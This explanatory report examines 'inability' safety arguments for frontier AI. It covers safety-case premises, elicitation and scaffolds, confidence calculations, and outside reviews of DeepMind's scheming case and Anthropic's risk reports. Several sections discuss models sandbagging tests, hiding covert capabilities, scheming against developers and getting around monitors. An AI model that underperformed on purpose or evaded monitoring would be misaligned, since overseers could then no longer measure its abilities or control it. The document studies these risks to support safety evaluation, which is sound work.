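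A larger budget alone would probably have changed little for Opus 4.8, because both agents left more than half of their money for model use unspent. A scaffold that used the money better might have helped, and two-thirds of the coauthors surveyed beforehand thought a failure might be due to the scaffold. The researchers therefore repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and restarted the agent whenever it stopped early. The resulting paper was no better overall, although Sol found more realistic data. This makes it harder to blame the first scaffold, but the team had spent less time refining the second. Sol also used up its $3,000 in just over two days, so a larger budget might have mattered for that model.

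Kirgis and colleagues disclose that the reviewers knew AI had written the papers, and that some of the study's leaders were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. Bias seems unlikely to explain the whole result, since even the agents' own AI reviewer kept rejecting the drafts. Bias could matter more for a paper close to the standard for acceptance.

The study supports the claim that these models, with these scaffolds and budgets, couldn't produce a publishable answer to either question on their own. It is much weaker evidence about what they could do with a supervisor. A researcher could address the weakness seen in the logs with little effort, by checking in once a day and telling the agent to abandon a failing idea.

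Both claims of inability may also soon be out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November report on METR's tests of public models, add that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Anyone who uses either study to describe AI in general will need to test newer models.

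## Safety arguments that rest on inability

Claims about what a model can't do matter most when developers use them to decide whether it is safe to release. If a model isn't capable enough to cause some serious harm, nobody has to rely on its good behaviour or on safeguards that someone might get around. Researchers call this reasoning an inability argument. The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* points out that people make this argument implicitly whenever they use capability tests to show that a system is safe.

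Developers can make the argument explicit in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The nuclear, rail and car industries already use them. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) compares an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is a baby who can't walk (inability), is in jail (control), or is too law-abiding to steal (trustworthiness). The owner might also take the word of a reliable security firm (deference).

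A sound inability argument would hold even if the developer removed every restriction and let anyone download the model, just as a baby couldn't steal an unguarded diamond. A jailed robber, by contrast, could escape and steal it.

### The premises

The table simplifies the argument that Clymer and colleagues describe. If all five premises are true, the developer concludes that the risk is acceptable.

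| Premise | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| The harm requires certain abilities | A way to cause the harm without them |
| A model with those abilities could do the test tasks | A model that has the abilities but can't do the tasks |
| If this model could do the tasks, the testers would have found out | A prompt, tool or training method they missed |
| The model failed the tasks | A scoring error |
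| This won't change while the model is in use | A new method that gets the model to succeed |

The asymmetry between "can" and "cannot" most directly threatens the premise that testers would have found the capability if the system had it. Without that premise, a failed test is evidence only about the prompts and tools they tried. The last premise is even harder to support, because it covers methods that nobody has invented yet. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) includes a short inability argument for a widely available system, but warns that such an argument might not be sound even for near-future systems.

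### A template for hacking

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out a detailed inability argument about hacking. The team came from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute.

One safety case starts with the claim that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and divides attacks into familiar kinds and new kinds that AI might make possible. Because nobody can test for an attack that nobody has imagined, the developer relies on watching for new kinds after release, revising the safety case if they appear, and being able to take the model offline quickly.

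For familiar attacks, the developer describes who might attack, how, and what they might target. For example, a technically trained person without hacking expertise might use the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer tests the easiest harmful scenarios, reasoning that a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones. This is sensible, but testers can misjudge which tasks are easy for a model. Researchers made this mistake when they measured the difficulty of river-crossing puzzles by the number of pairs.

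The test tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, and the pass mark is based on human performance. As an invented example, suppose non-experts with only a search engine solve 10% of the challenges, and junior security professionals solve 40%. If non-experts with the model solve 22%, the developer can argue that the model doesn't raise them to the professionals' level.

This argument works only if the testers brought out the model's full capabilities. Goemans and colleagues consider that testers may not have tried hard enough, or that the model may have deliberately underperformed. A modest effort may be enough if the concern is amateur attackers. For more sophisticated attackers, testers should use the best known prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning, and ideally continue until no known approach would predictably bring a large improvement.

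Even that standard leaves out methods the testers don't know about. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that some people have reasons to keep better methods secret, and that a government might have a private collection of software flaws to train a model on. They also warn that commercial pressure could lead testers to choose tasks the model does badly. Independent reviewers can check the choice of tasks, but they may not know the secret methods either.

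### What can change after release

An inability argument may be reasonable when the developer makes it and fail later. Users outnumber testers and share the methods they find.

Scaffolds can also improve quickly. Google's Project Naptime raised the best score on one kind of memory fault from 5% to 100%. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, add that the model, GPT-4 Turbo, reached 71% on the first attempt, so most of the improvement came from the scaffold rather than the extra attempts. An inability argument based on the 5% figure would have held for only a few months.

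If the developer publishes the weights, or someone steals them, attackers can fine-tune the model and remove its safeguards. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a thief also gains the advantages that testers have over ordinary users, so an argument about what a model can't do may depend on how well its developer guards the weights.

A system can also gain abilities as people use it. Clymer and colleagues imagine a model that keeps learning after release and, over hundreds of conversations with biology professors, picks up missing steps in making a biological weapon. A scaffold that stores notes could have a similar effect without changing the model's weights. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which reworks a safety case from Google DeepMind, lists an unresolved doubt that tools, memory and accumulated context might add abilities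 the tested model lacked.

### Underperformance on purpose

A model is "sandbagging" when it deliberately underperforms on a test, perhaps to avoid restrictions. A better prompt might not reveal what such a model can do, because the model would still have a reason to hold back. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, but expected the possibility to matter more as models improved.

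Fine-tuning can help detect sandbagging because it can train the model to do its best. It often restored hidden performance in the password-locked models, though researchers had created those locks and the models were not choosing to underperform. Developers can also compare a model's scores with the trend for earlier models. An unexpected drop on dangerous tasks would be suspicious but not proof, because abilities sometimes change abruptly for ordinary reasons.

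In Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Clymer worries more about ordinary failures of fine-tuning than about models that cleverly resist it. A model may do a task best in a way that no person would think to demonstrate. If it is trained to imitate people, its performance could then understate what it can do, even if it isn't hiding anything.

### Can a test set an upper limit?

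Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can set a lower limit on a model's abilities but not an upper one. Clymer defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that sets an upper limit on how dangerous particular models will be in a particular setting. These views conflict less than they seem to, because they largely concern different limits. Barnett and Thiergart mean a limit on everything the model could do under any conditions, while Clymer means a limit on what will happen when certain people use it under fixed conditions.

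Clymer's approach uses testers who are stronger than the attackers to stand in for them, much as a developer does when testing a bounded denial. In Clymer's example, 100 full-time testers probably outnumber all the lone terrorists who might try to misuse the model, and are probably more skilled. The open-source community as a whole is more capable than the testers, but they can use any better scaffold it publishes, so they can stay ahead of the terrorists.

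Barnett and Thiergart agree that tests can in principle measure the risk of misuse if testers are better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities. But they think current tests are extremely likely to miss important abilities or ways to cause harm, and they doubt that testers could match a government with secret expertise and a large budget.

For a model that stays on its developer's servers, Clymer's approach seems right as long as the expected attackers are amateurs. A developer can estimate what a few amateurs could do with the model next month without knowing everything it could do. The estimate can still be wrong, because all 100 testers could overlook a method that an attacker then finds by luck. Attackers may also use a newly published method before the developer repeats the tests.

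Barnett and Thiergart are right about models with public weights, because the developer can't keep the conditions fixed or withdraw the model. But they go too far when they write that success on a task "conclusively establishes" an ability, since a model may have memorised the answers or exploited a scoring error. They also say that failure to find an ability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks it, but that depends on the test. In the earlier calculation, failing a test that reveals an ability 90% of the time when the model has it lowered the chance that the model had it from 50% to about 9%.

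Researchers disagree more deeply about models that might cause harm on their own initiative. Testers have to be better than such a model at finding its abilities, because it might use ones they never discovered. Barnett and Thiergart think no amount of testing a model's behaviour can solve this problem. Clymer calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question" and suggests testing a version of the model trained to act as dangerously as it can.

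Clymer's suggestion is promising when people can recognise the model's best work. They don't always have to produce it themselves. For example, a computer can check a proof that no mathematician has found. Clymer acknowledges that training might not bring out the model's best performance on abilities that people can neither demonstrate nor check. Barnett and Thiergart's objection is strongest in those cases.

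### How much confidence the argument can carry

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried to calculate how confident a developer could be in the hacking template's conclusion. They took a small part of the argument, whose seven components all had to hold, and combined the confidence in each component in two ways.

One method multiplies the seven probabilities, which assumes that the components are independent. The other adds up each component's chance of being wrong. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 7%, even if the components are not independent. The table shows the results of both methods for several levels of confidence.

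| Confidence in each component | Overall, multiplying | Overall, adding doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | At least 30% |
| 95% | 70% | At least 65% |
| 99% | 93% | At least 93% |
| 99.3% | 95% | At least 95% |
| 99.9% | 99.3% | At least 99.3% |

To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a developer needs about 99.3% confidence in each of seven components. Barrett and colleagues think this would be very hard to reach, especially for judgements about the future, and the full argument has many more than seven components.

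A single weak premise can also limit confidence in the whole argument. Suppose a developer is 99.9% confident in each of six premises but only 80% confident in a seventh, that the testers would have found the ability if the system had it. Overall confidence is then just under 80%, and more work on the other six premises can hardly raise it.

An inability argument can fail without harm occurring. The model might have the dangerous ability while nobody uses it, or safeguards might stop those who try. So a developer's 95% confidence in the argument doesn't imply a 5% chance of disaster. Suppose the argument fails 5% of the time, and serious harm follows in one in 100 of those cases. The chance of harm by this route is then 0.05%. The developer would need evidence from outside the inability argument to support the one-in-100 figure.

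Independent arguments for the same conclusion would also help. If two such arguments each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is only 1%. Two sets of tests that share an inadequate scaffold don't provide this protection, because that one flaw could invalidate both. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether any practical method could reach the confidence needed for the most serious harms.

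### What outside reviewers found in a real case

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers hadn't intended. To do so, it would need to be as good at acting unnoticed as the most skilled people. It would also need situational awareness, which is knowledge of its own circumstances, such as how people oversee it. Their tests suggested that it lacked these abilities.

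Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on DeepMind's scheming inability safety case. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) question whether severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Both changes got past ordinary checks without anyone needing to hide them.

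Knight Capital's loss is below the $1 billion the reviewers set as the level for severe financial harm, but CrowdStrike's is well above it. Both were accidents, so they don't show that Gemini could have caused something similar on purpose, but they do show that a developer can't assume severe harm requires exceptional stealth. The premise that a harm requires some ability covers every way of causing that harm, so one exception refutes it, however thorough the tests are.

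The reviewers found the tests moderately good evidence that Gemini did badly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the same abilities in real use. DeepMind hadn't specified whether its case covered the model alone or the model with tools, memory and safeguards, and it hadn't ruled out sandbagging. The case could go out of date quickly, because developers have a reason to improve situational awareness, which makes AI products more useful. The reviewers applied the standard for a release decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case for one or meant it only as research.

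*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component* makes DeepMind's inability argument part of a larger one that relies mainly on control and other safeguards. Many of the doubts would defeat the inability argument on its own but matter less to the combined case. According to the paper, there is good reason to drop the inability part entirely.

The AI Security Institute expects that replacing an inability argument with one based on safeguards would still leave some claims of inability. For example, a monitor protects people only if neither the model nor its users can get around it. That claim is narrower than a claim that the model can't cause harm under any conditions, and the developer can test it on the system it actually runs. But one successful way around the monitor would still refute it.

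### Margins and repeat testing

Developers can allow for hidden abilities by requiring a model to fall well short of the dangerous level. Clymer and colleagues call this gap a margin of safety and suggest measuring it with easier versions of the dangerous task. A model that can't carry out even a simple, guided attack is further from that level than one that fails only at the last step of a difficult attack.

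The margin should depend on how much the result might improve with better elicitation. In the invented hacking test, non-experts with the model scored 22%, 18 points below the professionals. That margin may be too small, because a better scaffold and more attempts raised GPT-4o's score on real hacking challenges from 31% to 93%. The AI Security Institute says confidence in an inability argument should fall as test results approach the dangerous level, because small errors in the tests or the pass mark then matter more.

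Repeating the tests as methods improve helps only if the developer acts on the results. Goemans and colleagues warn that companies would have strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a popular model, even if they could.

Developers can sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories whose models could pose the most serious risks commit to using at least state-of-the-art elicitation. They have to reduce the risk that testers miss abilities or that the model deceives the testers, and to match the elicitation skills of the people likely to misuse the model. These developers therefore have to support the premise that testers would have found an ability if the model had it. The premise could still be false, because even the best current methods may miss an ability.

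### Acting when nobody can rule out an ability

Some developers have adopted safeguards without proof that a model is dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a set of protections against theft of the model's weights and misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model was capable enough to require these protections, but said it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had done for earlier models.

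OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent (July 2025) and GPT-5's reasoning model (August 2025) as "High" risk in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that either had reached that level.

These decisions changed what developers had to establish from a failed test. If a developer adds safeguards only after a model demonstrates a dangerous ability, weak testing makes the model look safer and saves the company money. If it instead adds safeguards unless it can rule the ability out, weak testing leaves them in place, so the company has a reason to test thoroughly if it wants to avoid their cost.

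How sure a developer must be that a model lacks a dangerous ability depends on the cost of safeguards and the harm they would prevent. Suppose safeguards cost $1 million and would prevent the $50 million of harm that releasing a dangerous model would cause on average. They are then worth having whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above 2%. In the earlier calculation, a 9% chance remained after the test found no dangerous ability, so the developer would still need the safeguards. For such a result to lower the chance from 50% to 2%, the test would have to reveal a dangerous ability about 98% of the time when the model has one.

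Precautions also have drawbacks. In that calculation, the developer would restrict 100 harmless models to catch ten dangerous ones. Real safeguards may also block legitimate biology research. "We cannot rule it out" is therefore a good reason for precautions, but not evidence that a model has an ability. A headline that reports such a decision as proof that the model can help build weapons is wrong, because the developer has only failed to show that the model can't.

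### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic now publishes reports on whether its models could cause a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several parts of them. The February 2026 report rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker Anthropic models automating research and development as "very low", but METR (2026) didn't think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model did too well for METR to set one, and it solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had tested. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects that take several weeks. It based this judgment on the model's mistakes in its tests, the trend in earlier models and a little information from Anthropic.

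Those other kinds of evidence are legitimate, but they support a different argument from the one in the table. The tests no longer show a model failing at tasks well below the dangerous level, and the conclusion depends partly on assuming that progress has followed its usual path. When METR (2026) assessed the newer Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests of its own. An outside assessment made this way can be reasonable, but it is less independent of the developer.

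Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers the danger that a model might cause harm by acting against its developers' intentions. It first claims that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harmful things unnoticed. Other claims concern the models' alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) and the safeguards that might stop them. Anthropic lists as a limitation that covert capabilities might be stronger than it believes and could change suddenly as models grow.

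Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training, and described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

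The review was relatively brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but METR says Anthropic removed nothing and the conclusions did not change. METR had much more access to private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought the models Anthropic had in mid-July might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

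An early warning threshold is supposed to be well below the dangerous level, so a model can cross it without making a catastrophe likely. But if a developer can't tell whether its models have crossed it, the threshold gives less warning than intended. Barnett and Thiergart pointed out in 2024 that warning signs might appear too late for the next round of tests, or at the same time as the dangerous ability itself.

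Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely mostly on inability at first, then on control, and later on trustworthiness. They rated inability arguments as weak for very capable systems, because an AI that could do half of all intellectual work, measured by economic value, would probably have some dangerous abilities. According to METR, limited ability was still the main reason the risk from Anthropic's models was low in July. If a later model lacks those limits, Anthropic will have to rely on the monitoring and alignment evidence that METR found inadequate.
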